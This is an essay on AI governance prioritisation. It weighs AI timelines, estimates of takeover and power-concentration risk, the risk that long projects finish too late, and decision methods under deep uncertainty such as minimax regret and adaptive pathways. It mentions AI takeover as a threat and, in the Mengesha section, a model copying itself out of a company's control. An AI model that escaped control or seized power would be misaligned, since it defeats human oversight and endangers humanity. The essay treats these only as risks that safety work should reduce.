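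If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading US companies very probably develops it first. Takeoff is fast and driven mainly by better software, governments have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreement exists. By 2035, the US probably still leads, but China may have caught up, and institutions have had nearly a decade to get used to AI. Takeoff is probably slower. By 2045, China and the US are about equally likely to lead, AI has spread through the economy, and takeoff is probably slower still, which might give people time to use large amounts of human-level AI labour on the remaining problems.

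Taylor and MacAskill split the good that people can do into two kinds. *Takeover impact* comes from reducing the risk that AI seizes control from humanity, and equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from making that future better, for instance by preventing a coup carried out with AI, and equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Each kind of work is therefore worth more when the other problem is likely to go well.

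To estimate the value of the future without a takeover, the two authors assume that nearly all of that value depends on reaching a "near-best" future. They multiply the chances of clearing four obstacles, each conditional on clearing the earlier ones.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
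| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and reaching good compromises | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

For 2027, Taylor's figures give 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.27 for 2035. Her published figure for 2045 is 0.14, although the four factors multiply to about 0.16, and with either number 2035 ranks highest and 2045 lowest.

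The 76% in the table's first row is the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Taylor's estimate starts with the chance that one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate all the others. In the 2027 scenario, she gives the US an 85% chance of this and China 10%. She puts the risk of a coup in a dominant US at 22%, and the risk of extreme concentration under a dominant China at about 50%. The US therefore contributes 18.7 percentage points of risk and China 5, for a total of about 24%. By 2045, the US contributes only about 2.5 points and China 25. On short timelines, the danger is mostly that a small group seizes power during a fast takeoff, while on long timelines it is mostly that an authoritarian state leads.

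The 2035 scenario avoids the worst of both, so each author rates it highest. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. For 2027 to be the better target, the same effort would have to reduce the risk in the 2027 scenario by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures (0.27 divided by 0.21), or by more than 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

Forethought deliberately left probability out of these ratios. A researcher who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 can halve them, to about 0.65 and 0.77. Work on 2027 would then be the better choice even if it reduced risk somewhat less than work on 2035.

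Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the last two obstacles, which are the hardest to judge. Multiplying only the first two rows gives results that differ by less than 10% across the three scenarios for either author. Taylor calls her figures for the last two rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the final one. MacAskill's figures for good enough values are low partly because of the idea that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism might qualify. Someone who rejects that idea, or who cares mainly about avoiding disaster, has little reason to prefer 2035 on these grounds.

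The note's advice depends on who is acting:

- **Researchers and policymakers who know the field and can start at once** should probably focus on short timelines if they work on takeover. Skilled people will be scarce, and they can do more to reduce the risk.
- **Funders working on takeover** should focus on scenarios closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and a slower takeoff might allow funders to hire AI researchers in large numbers.
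- **People trying to improve the future after takeover has been avoided** should tentatively focus on longer timelines, such as 2045, because humanity is more likely to get that far. Taylor and MacAskill are unsure whether such people could achieve more or less on those timelines.

Growth in resources helps explain the advice to funders. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so some of the best opportunities might be gone by then.

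The third piece of advice seems too broad for governance research. Taylor and MacAskill count preventing coups as trajectory work, which they would aim at long timelines. But by Taylor's figures, a coup in a dominant US accounts for 18.7 points of risk in the 2027 scenario and about 2.5 in the 2045 scenario. If research on preventing such coups could halve the risk in either scenario, it would remove more than seven times as much in 2027. The chance of avoiding AI takeover is better in the 2045 scenario, but that is unlikely to make up the difference. With only a year to act, the same effort might cut the 2027 risk by less than half, but the cut would have to be far smaller for 2045 to be the better target.

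The authors warn against relying on their ranking. They had expected longer timelines to come out ahead, but changed their minds after thinking about China's likely influence. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise "on a different day", could easily have put short timelines first. They consider the main lesson conceptual: people should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk. That lesson doesn't depend on their figures.

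### The case for short timelines

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks early scenarios have more leverage. *Timelines to what?*, a June 2026 post on the blog Multiplier, condenses his reasons into two. Early scenarios are neglected, because on longer timelines world leaders and many other people will start to take notice, and existing projects will have time to work. They are also more tractable, because researchers already know roughly which companies and countries would build the technology, how they would build it and which politicians would be in charge. Work on an immediate, concrete problem may also go better than work on a distant one.

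The post's author, who writes as tlevin, calculates this from the importance of the decisions people will make in each period, rather than from the date when AI reaches a threshold, since some crucial decisions will come before that date and others well after it. Greenblatt endorsed a rough division: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. tlevin then multiplies the first period by 3 for its extra leverage and the last by one third. After rescaling to a total of 100%, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, which moves the years before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest.

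The leverage adjustment can change a career decision. In the post's example, a two-year master's degree in public policy makes its holder 40% more effective in each later year. The degree is worth taking without the adjustment, but once leverage is included, the student does better to skip the degree and start work in 2027.

The multipliers of 3 and one third are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin admits they may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 2 and one half, the period before 2029 would get about 32%, which is still the largest share but no longer close to half.

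Greenblatt's case and Forethought's estimates are more compatible than they look. Neglect and tractability affect how much a researcher can reduce risk, while the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are how much larger that reduction must be to justify working on 2027. If early work reduces takeover risk three times as much, it easily exceeds both ratios. Forethought reaches the same conclusion for experienced people who can start immediately. The two still disagree, mainly about funders and how much work should go into improving the future beyond preventing takeover.

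A master's degree is still useful if AI arrives at an unexpected time, but research written for a distant scenario, such as a paper about AI policy in 2040, has to guess at the companies, governments and technology of that time. Multiplier points out that such research is less valuable both because more people will work on the same problem later and because they will understand it better.

Changes in probability can easily outweigh these estimates of leverage, so researchers should expect to redo the calculation often. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. That nearly doubled the value of preparing for it, a bigger change than either of Forethought's ratios. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*,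 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that he used to expect superintelligence to take at least the better part of a decade and now expects it by 2030. Most of that change happened within three months. Others remain unconvinced that AI improving itself will lead to an explosion, and Naam (2026) sets out a sceptic's case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*

Jurkovic (2026) makes the most urgent version of the argument in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted a week after METR's report on Anthropic. Jurkovic thinks that, without a deliberate slowdown, superintelligence may arrive in early 2028. Avoiding catastrophe may well then require a pause or drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months, and Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things that will not help in time. Jurkovic argues that they should instead press AI companies to slow down voluntarily,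 lobby California's government or, if a major incident occurs, lobby Washington. For outside researchers, Jurkovic recommends measuring how far AI has automated AI research, which would lay the technical groundwork for a pause. This case for short timelines falls on the strategy side of the 2014 distinction, because it aims to make the fast scenario less likely.

But a scenario can be neglected because little can be done about it. *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) gives a 70% probability that national government policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030, and suggests promoting a security mindset inside AI companies. If that is right, a policy researcher whose only audience is a legislature may have less leverage on short timelines, even if few others are working on them. Delaney similarly argues that someone who thinks the Trump administration is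 unusually unlikely to accept AI safety rules has a reason to aim their work at a later one.

The overall level of AI risk also affects which scenarios to prioritize. If it is low, Delaney argues, much of the risk probably lies in unusually early scenarios where nobody was ready, so work should focus on those. If it is very high, early scenarios may be nearly hopeless, and effort may do more good in later ones where humanity has a real chance. Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines a bit stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. In the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reproduced, that would be around 2028, two years before the median.

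A neglected scenario also becomes less neglected as people start working on it. Under Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic returns, and if today's work is equally relevant to both scenarios, total effort should be divided in proportion to their probabilities. If AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, people should move towards the early scenario until it has 30% of the total work. That total includes future work by others, which is why the early scenario deserves more than 30% of today's effort. Once the field reaches that balance, the next researcher gains nothing by choosing the early scenario. tlevin is not sure that the AI safety field is far from the right balance now.

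People with the same forecasts should therefore make different choices. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and in key government posts should focus on very short timelines, because they can act now, and that secondary-school pupils should focus on longer ones.

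## Should researchers start projects that may finish too late?

A governance researcher can often choose between a report that will be ready next year and a book, a new institute or a treaty proposal that needs five years or more. The longer project may do far more good, but AI may transform the world before anyone finishes it. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* lists five ways the date of a piece of work affects its value. He wrote it in July 2014, when most experts thought human-level AI was decades away.

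### Five effects of timing

One reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. People foresee distant events poorly, so early work often addresses the wrong problem. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learns that policy mattered more, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. A lawyer drafting an AI licensing law in 2014 would have had to guess what kind of system needed a licence and who would build it. Ord thought it plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

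The other four effects favour working early. *Course setting* means checking whether a group is heading in the right direction. If ten think tanks are writing rules for companies when treaties matter more, a review that shows this in the first year rather than the fifth spares them four years of misdirected work. *Self-improvement* is similar, because people get more use out of a skill the sooner they learn it. A policy analyst who learns how developers train models can use that knowledge in every later project.

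*Growth* is work that produces more workers or money, such as a training programme for AI policy advisers whose graduates train others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. He warned that growing too quickly might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

*Serial depth* matters when work has stages that must happen in order. Before inspectors can enforce a treaty on AI, governments must agree what to limit, engineers must find a way to check it, and somebody must test the method. Extra staff cannot do all of this at once. Ord was least certain about this effect, because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. Governance seems slower. More than four years passed between the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and the date its rules on general-purpose models began to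 apply.

In 2014 Ord concluded that people should first build up flexible resources, such as money, influence and advocates, and leave most research on specific risks for later decades. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. The advice changes when there is much less time, because a movement that grows by 20% a year is about 95 times larger after 25 years, 9 times larger after 12, and only 1.4 times larger after two. Ord's current median forecast leaves roughly 12 years, and the AI Futures Project's newest forecasts leave less than two. Researchers can also better judge which work will be useful, since they can now see which companies and methods they are dealing with. Both changes favour direct work over building capacity.

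In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum drew readers' attention back to Ord's essay, which he had posted there alongside the Global Priorities Project version. A curator asked whether the community should have spent the decade since then building more funding, expertise and cohesion. One reader thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other work had repeatedly drained its sources of growth, but nobody offered a way to measure this.

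### The discount for finishing late

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord calculates that the risk of finishing too late reduces a book's expected value by 20%. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within the five years a book needs to have real impact. He almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, and he later assumed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

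An author deciding whether to write the slow project needs to compare it with a quicker one. Let *R* be how many times as much good the slow project would do as the quick one if both finished in time. Let *s* be the chance that the slow project finishes before AI arrives, and *q* the chance that the quick one does. The slow project is the better choice if *R* × *s* > *q*, or equivalently if *R* > *q*/*s*.

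Kokotajlo's shorter distribution puts a 28% chance on the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and 35% on the next. A book begun in March 2026 would be due a little over halfway through the next term, so it has about a 50% chance of being in time. The last row of the table illustrates an even shorter timeline. Its one-year figure is the midpoint of the range Lifland and colleagues gave in November for the chance that AI better than top experts arrives before 2028, and its five-year figure is invented.

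| Forecast | One-year project in time (*q*) | Five-year project in time (*s*) | Slow project must be better by a factor of (*q*/*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | nearly 100% | 80% | 1.25 |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | 90% | about 50% | 1.8 |
| Very short timeline | 50% | 10% | 5 |

A book that would do 1.5 times as much good as a quick report is worth writing on Ord's forecast but not on Kokotajlo's. If the book would do ten times as much good, it is the better choice in all three rows. In the last row, its expected value is 10 × 0.1 = 1, against 0.5 for the report. Short timelines reduce the quick project's expected value too, which is easy to forget when discounting only the slow one. With *q* at 50%, the report is the better choice only if the chance of finishing the book in time is below 5%.

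Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

The deadline for a governance project is when people can no longer shape the outcome, as tlevin argues. Ord and Kokotajlo forecast different thresholds, and neither is exactly that deadline.

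Forecasts also change faster than projects finish. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video on why many experts' timelines had lengthened, but opinion was already swinging back by the time he published it. Someone writing a book that takes five years can stop partway if a later forecast suggests it would finish too late.

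Researchers can also reduce the discount by publishing parts of the work as they finish them. Suppose the chance of being in time falls steadily from 90% after one year to 50% after five. A five-year book that is useless until complete keeps 50% of its value. If each year's work instead produces a paper worth a fifth of the total, the project keeps about 70%. Publishing in parts suits a study of existing law better than a treaty, which has no effect until governments sign it.

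### Regret and specialisation

In an August interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord allows that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value because AI could come first. But he argues that the project is still clearly worth doing if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if AI suddenly made years of their work pointless. They might feel like a "chump", but that would not show they had chosen badly. By his estimate, an author has a 1 in 5 chance of finishing a book too late, but writing it can still be the best decision. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Someone who writes only short reports until 2040 may have missed the chance to found an important institution, but no single event will make that clear to them.

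This kind of regret is an emotion, whereas the "regret" in minimax regret, a formal decision rule, is how much worse a choice turned out than the best alternative. Anticipating the emotion can still help a researcher judge how a failed project would affect them personally. A person who would be unemployable or burnt out after a failed five-year project should count that as a reason against starting it.

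Ord recommends specialisation in response to this uncertainty. Governments and the AI safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but each person does not have to prepare for all of them. He compares this to a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, and it also needs to start on earthworks to divert the lava, which take more than a year to build. Different people can work on each. In AI governance, someone advising a minister this month should carry on, while someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should not abandon it just because AI might come first.

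A community could instead put everyone on short projects now and turn to long ones later if AI has not arrived. Delaney sees some merit in this, since people who prepared for early AI would have time to make a new plan. But he makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. Forethought also warns that some preparation for long timelines becomes less effective if delayed. Its examples include supporting junior politicians who may later hold powerful offices and helping to build an AI safety field in China.

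### Where the advice could fail

The case for slow projects depends on large payoffs, which are easy to overestimate. Ord's main example is Giving What We Can, which he founded with Will MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate more to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, so he has achieved far more than he could have by donating alone. But most new organisations don't grow this much. If one in ten slow projects does ten times as much good as a quick report and the other nine do nothing, their average payoff is the same as the report's, even before any discount for AI. The *R* in the calculation has to be an average over all the projects that looked equally promising at the start.

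The discount also doesn't account for how neglected early scenarios are, which Ord acknowledges can matter more than the risk of finishing late. Suppose that a quick project does three times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later, the multiplier tlevin uses for the years before 2029. To break even, the slow project must then be better by a factor of 1.75 on Ord's forecast, 3.4 on Kokotajlo's and 13 on the very short timeline, where even ten times the payoff is not enough.

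Greenblatt took this side in a comment on the Forethought essay. He agreed with much of it but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. If full automation is the deadline, these figures are close to Kokotajlo's row in the table. He also expected work for early scenarios to carry over to later ones better than the reverse. He was most persuaded by the objection that improving the future beyond avoiding takeover also matters, which may favour a focus on longer timelines. He did not accept it, but said he was very uncertain.

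His argument is weaker for people who have little to offer in the near term. Another commenter found Ord's essay heartening for those who are too young or have too few resources to help on short timelines. A student who gave up a career to try to stop superintelligence now would get only one attempt. For such a person, the quick project may be worth almost nothing, so a slow one can be much better even if it will probably finish too late.

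Michael Dickens doubts that some long projects can finish at all. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) considers problems that would remain even if AI did what its makers intended, such as mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and mistakes about ethics. He says there has been depressingly little progress on comparable philosophical problems in 300 years, and he does not expect much in the next ten. A five-year discount does not help with a problem that may take fifty years or more. Dickens thinks a pause in AI development is the best answer, though he is not sure one is achievable. He repeated the argument in reply to Ord, adding that he had seen almost no research on how anyone would solve these problems if AI came soon.

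In a reply to Dickens's 2025 essay, a researcher who writes as Tax Geek said they also want a global pause but have no idea how to help bring one about, whereas they can see some ways to reduce the concentration of power. That seems a reasonable basis for choosing a project, provided the project has a realistic finishing date. Dickens is also reasonable to demand that an agenda on such problems explain what it would achieve if AI arrived early.

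Ord's calculation also assumes that a late project is useless at worst, but some would do harm. Suppose a campaign for an international inspectorate would do four times as much good as a short report and has a 50% chance of finishing in time. Its expected value is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If AI arrives halfway through, the campaign might be occupying the few diplomats who understand AI just when governments need them for an emergency. If that did twice as much harm as a short report does good, the campaign's expected value would fall to 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The short report's expected value is 0.9 on Kokotajlo's forecast, so the campaign's advantage would shrink from 1.1 to 0.1. Projects aimed at early AI can also do harm. One of Greenblatt's critics argued that companies such as Anthropic had used short timelines to justify pushing AI forward.

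Specialisation works best if somebody knows what everyone else is working on, and at present nobody seems to. Ord believes that people who work professionally on AI risk already lean strongly, perhaps too strongly, towards early scenarios, but he admits he cannot see all the work being done. Dickens thinks they hedge too little against early AI, because they do too much research on solving alignment and too little work on lengthening timelines. Both are relying on impressions. If a hundred researchers read the same persuasive essay and each decides alone that long projects are neglected, they may all switch at once and leave the early scenario uncovered.

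### What funders can do

A researcher can take on only one or two long projects at a time, but a large funder can support dozens. Still, the funder can't reduce the risk that they all finish too late just by supporting more of them. If transformative AI arrives in the third year, every five-year project will be too late. The funder has to vary the finishing dates so that some work is complete whenever transformative AI arrives.

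Funders can also more easily find out how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline, a question Delaney raises. They could start by asking applicants when they expect their work to be useful and publishing the totals. Individual researchers could then see which dates lacked people.

A funder can offer a long grant without committing to the full term. It can release the money in stages, ask for something usable each year, and check the latest forecasts before each payment. It can also bear some of the researchers' personal risk, for example by promising a year's salary to those whose projects AI overtakes. That would make it easier for someone without savings or a secure job to accept a promising five-year project.

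Money is one of the flexible resources that Ord recommended building up in 2014, because its owner can wait to decide how to spend it. A funder can therefore keep a reserve for whichever scenario arrives, but would struggle to spend much of it well if AI came within a year or two.

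## How can a research agenda be chosen without trusted probabilities?

Ord's discount for a slow book and tlevin's weights for each period both start from forecasts, which keep changing. A team can revise its plans with each new forecast, or it can choose an agenda in a way that depends less on any forecast being right. Planners in water management, climate policy and defence have worked on the second approach for decades, and they call the problem *deep uncertainty*.

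*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the uncertain quantities in that model, or the value of the possible outcomes. AI governance faces all three problems. Researchers disagree about the model, including whether automated AI research would keep accelerating itself. Their median dates for similar thresholds differ by decades. Even co-authors such as Taylor and MacAskill value the same future very differently, partly because they disagree about which values are good enough.

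People can still write down probabilities under these conditions, as Ord and Kokotajlo have, but a legislator, a funder and a researcher may disagree about them.

### Three projects and two rules

Suppose a team has time for one of three projects. Project F is an emergency plan for the first weeks of an intelligence explosion. Project S is a long, industry-by-industry study of how courts and regulators should handle AI. Project R trains civil servants to test AI systems. The payoffs below are in invented units of good done.

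| Project | Payoff if takeoff is fast | Payoff if takeoff is slow | Regret if fast | Regret if slow | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 10 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| S | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Let *p* be the probability of a fast takeoff. The expected value of F is 10*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*. For S it is 8 − 8*p*, and for R it is always 5. R therefore has the highest expected value only if *p* is between 0.375 and 0.444. S is best below that range and F above it. Even within the range, R leads by at most about 0.3, when *p* is about 0.41 and F and S are both worth 4.7. A team whose estimate rose from 35% to 50% over a few months would switch from S to R and then to F.

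*Minimax regret*, a rule associated with the statistician L. J. Savage, selects the project whose worst regret is smallest, without using probabilities. Regret is the gap between a project's payoff and the best available payoff in the same scenario. If takeoff is fast, the best available payoff is 10, so R, with a payoff of 5, has a regret of 5. R has the smallest worst regret, so the rule selects it whether the chance of a fast takeoff is 10% or 90%.

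Maximising expected value is the same as minimising average regret, with each future weighted by its probability. If *p* is 0.9, the average regrets are 0.7 for F, 9 for S and 4.8 for R, so F is best. Under minimax regret, F's possible regret of 7 counts in full, even though it has only a 10% chance of happening. That would be a mistake if the team knew *p* was 0.9, but it is more reasonable when team members defend 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 equally well.

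Choosing by expected value assumes that the probabilities are good enough to justify risking a loss in one future for a gain in another. Choosing by minimax regret assumes that every listed future deserves to be taken seriously and that only the largest shortfall matters. Both rules need the payoffs, which are estimates of leverage and hardly more reliable than the probabilities. If R's payoff were 4 in each future instead of 5, R would still be the minimax regret choice, with a worst regret of 6, but it would not have the highest expected value at any probability.

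### Robust decision making

Savage's rule chooses from a fixed list. Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses regret to find the weak points of each option so that people can improve it. It goes in a loop:

1. **List.** The people involved write down their options, the uncertainties they cannot control, the measures by which they would judge success, and the possible relationships between all of these.
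2. **Run.** A computer model plays each option through hundreds to millions of futures. Analysts choose the futures to be as varied as possible, because the aim is to challenge the options and not to predict what will happen.
3. **Find the failures.** For each promising option, the analysts search for futures in which its regret is high and work out what those futures have in common.
4. **Revise.** They change the option to repair the weakness, often by letting it adapt to new information, and run it again.

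A strategy is robust if its regret stays small across a wide range of futures, judged by the values of the different people involved.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates the method with a climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000). The study compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and both together. It used a single figure for quantities that data had settled, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialisation, and a range for the others. A search algorithm picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent all the possible ones, and the analysts then concentrated on the five quantities that affected the decision most.

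The combined policy could do better than the tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the new technology brought increasing returns as it spread or people learned about it by adopting it. This gave policymakers a short list of conditions to investigate. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities at the end to map where each policy did better, but they didn't need to agree on a single forecast before starting.

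The same loop improves the team's choice between F, S and R. F fails when takeoff is slow because the plan is about particular companies in a particular month. Suppose the team rewrites it, so that much of the work becomes a general study of a government's emergency powers. The new version pays 8 if takeoff is fast and 4 if it is slow. Its worst regret is 4, which is lower than R's. It also has the highest expected value whenever *p* is between 0.33 and 0.6, a range nearly four times as wide as the one R had. R is now never the best choice on average. With these numbers, rewriting the project helps more than settling which decision rule is correct, since a team with *p* at 0.5 would choose the new version under either rule. (If the team can divide its time between F and S, it has still more options.)

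Lempert and colleagues reached a similar result in their own test case, global sustainable development over the 21st century. No fixed strategy was robust, so they turned to adaptive ones, including one with a "safety valve".

### Adaptive pathways

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013), planners first estimate how long each measure will keep working. A measure reaches its *tipping point* when it no longer meets its target, and the date depends on the scenario. Planners draw the measures as lines on a chart like a metro map. Each line ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show which other measures are still available. They then choose a few preferred routes, decide what they must do now to keep those routes open, and pick signposts with trigger values at which they should change lines.

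Haasnoot and colleagues tried this on the Rhine Delta in the Netherlands, where rising seas and drier summers threaten both flood protection and the supply of fresh water. Existing policy would probably be enough for about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about 10. After that, the Dutch could let the level of the IJsselmeer, a large lake, rise with the sea, or hold it down with much larger pumps. Choosing the pumps for flood protection would rule out later raising the lake to store extra fresh water for droughts. The timings are only illustrative, since the researchers assumed that the climate and the economy change at a steady rate.

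A voluntary testing agreement between a government and AI companies might work until one company refuses to take part. The government could then move to compulsory testing, but only if somebody had already drafted the law. A pathways map would show that drafting the law is urgent even if passing it isn't. A research team could build an agenda by looking for policy changes like this that take a long time to prepare.

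The method suits a slow takeoff much better than a fast one, because people need enough time to act between the trigger and the failure. Dutch planners have decades to act, but in a takeoff lasting weeks, several AI policies could reach their tipping points in the same month, and governments could use only replacements prepared beforehand.

### How far researchers have applied these methods to AI

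So far, AI governance researchers have borrowed the ideas behind these methods more than the computation. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends robust decision making by name. Frontier safety policies are documents in which AI companies set out which test results will trigger which safeguards. Mengesha argues that they concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies, cloud providers and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. For example, nobody has agreed what should happen if a model copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself.

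Mengesha proposes a public registry in which an authority would keep a library of scenarios and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. Organisations could exchange these plans without agreeing on how likely a disaster is, which is a real advantage. But the argument is qualitative, and Mengesha does not test any policy against a set of futures. The registry would mostly help with the first step of the method, the shared list.

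RAND's April 2026 review also reasons in words. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines:

- **Robust across scenarios:** technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capability trends, and forums for international coordination. These are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a very different technology.
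- **Dependent on timelines:** strict safety requirements in the near term, which assume short timelines, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes long ones.

Different evidence should prompt different policies. Security measures should respond to what a model can demonstrably do, before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to observed job losses, but governments have to start setting up retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance before the losses appear, because that takes years.

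The sorting is useful, but it assigns no payoffs, so nobody can use it to calculate how robust each policy is. It also depends on the dates chosen. A policy can be robust across 2030 and 2050 and still fail in 2027, when Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

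The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has built five scenarios that others can use. *The future of AI* calls them Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, and gives each two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one developer dominates. CFG says they are meant to help policymakers stress-test their policies.

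To build its scenarios, CFG narrowed 25 factors to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, the team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with comments from 20 experts. It deliberately gave no likelihoods. The scenarios do include numbers, such as training compute that initially grows 2.5 times a year in Plateau and 3.5 times a year in Takeoff, but the team fitted these to the stories. It did not use a model to test policies.

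CFG stopped updating the scenarios in April 2025, and some of them already need revision. In the Plateau scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, but METR found the opposite at Anthropic.

Other governance researchers have compared three global strategies on a grid of timelines against alignment difficulty. In the first, countries and companies develop AI cooperatively under shared rules; in the second, the US and its allies race to get a decisive lead; and in the third, the world halts frontier development. In their comparison, cooperation is best when timelines are long. The race looks better when timelines are under about five years and alignment is fairly easy. A halt is best when AI is extremely close, or when alignment is very hard and timelines aren't long.

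The researchers filled in this grid by judgement, without a model. Its most useful part resembles a pathways map. A government that starts with cooperation can later switch to either of the other strategies, but one that starts by racing would struggle to win back the trust that cooperation needs. This is a reason to start with cooperation even without knowing exactly where on the grid the world is.

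*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concludes from a review of the evidence that governments cannot rely on a single forecast of progress to 2030. It recommends regular revision and controls that depend on conditions. The series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* goes further, urging AI governance researchers to build their own simulation models.

Parts of such a model already exist. Gould and Bostock tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, and Gan tested a regulator's options under pessimistic and optimistic assumptions. Someone could test the same policies under thousands of combinations of assumptions and search for the combinations that make each policy fail. Governance would be harder to model, for example how long a ministry takes to act on a warning. A simulation that relied on guesses about this could produce answers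 that look precise but have little evidence to support them.

### Objections and replies

The results depend on which futures people list. Suppose the team choosing between F, S and R adds a third future, in which takeoff is fast but the leading developer is abroad and refuses to let outsiders test its systems. The trained testers are then useless, so R scores 0. S also scores 0, and F, the emergency plan, scores 8. R's worst regret rises to 8 while F's stays at 7, so F becomes the minimax regret choice.

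The choice also depends on which projects are listed. In the original example with two futures, the team could add a reckless fourth project that yields 16 if takeoff is fast and does 1 unit of harm if it is slow. The worst regrets would then be 7 for F, 16 for S, 11 for R and 9 for the new project. The team would switch from R to F, which now has the smallest worst regret, even though it doesn't want the project that caused the change.

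The published AI scenarios are open to this objection. CFG left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread without large-scale misuse. It did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered these futures unlikely. A ban on such models will therefore look better against CFG's scenarios than it should. CFG also dropped the question of whether a developer might go from half-automated AI research to superintelligence within a month, which matters a great deal when choosing between F and S. The grid of global strategies is based on the assumption that longer timelines generally mean slower takeoff, so it barely covers a sudden takeoff in 2035.

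Lempert and colleagues reply that analysts should make the list as varied as possible, including futures that seem implausible, because leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one, which people can remove later if it affects the result. This is good advice for finding weaknesses, but applying Savage's minimax regret rule to the whole list is risky because a single far-fetched future can decide the outcome. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. They add that when a group uses it, the rule can give a view the same weight however many people hold it, and participants can manipulate it. They therefore use regret to guide discussion, not to make the decision.

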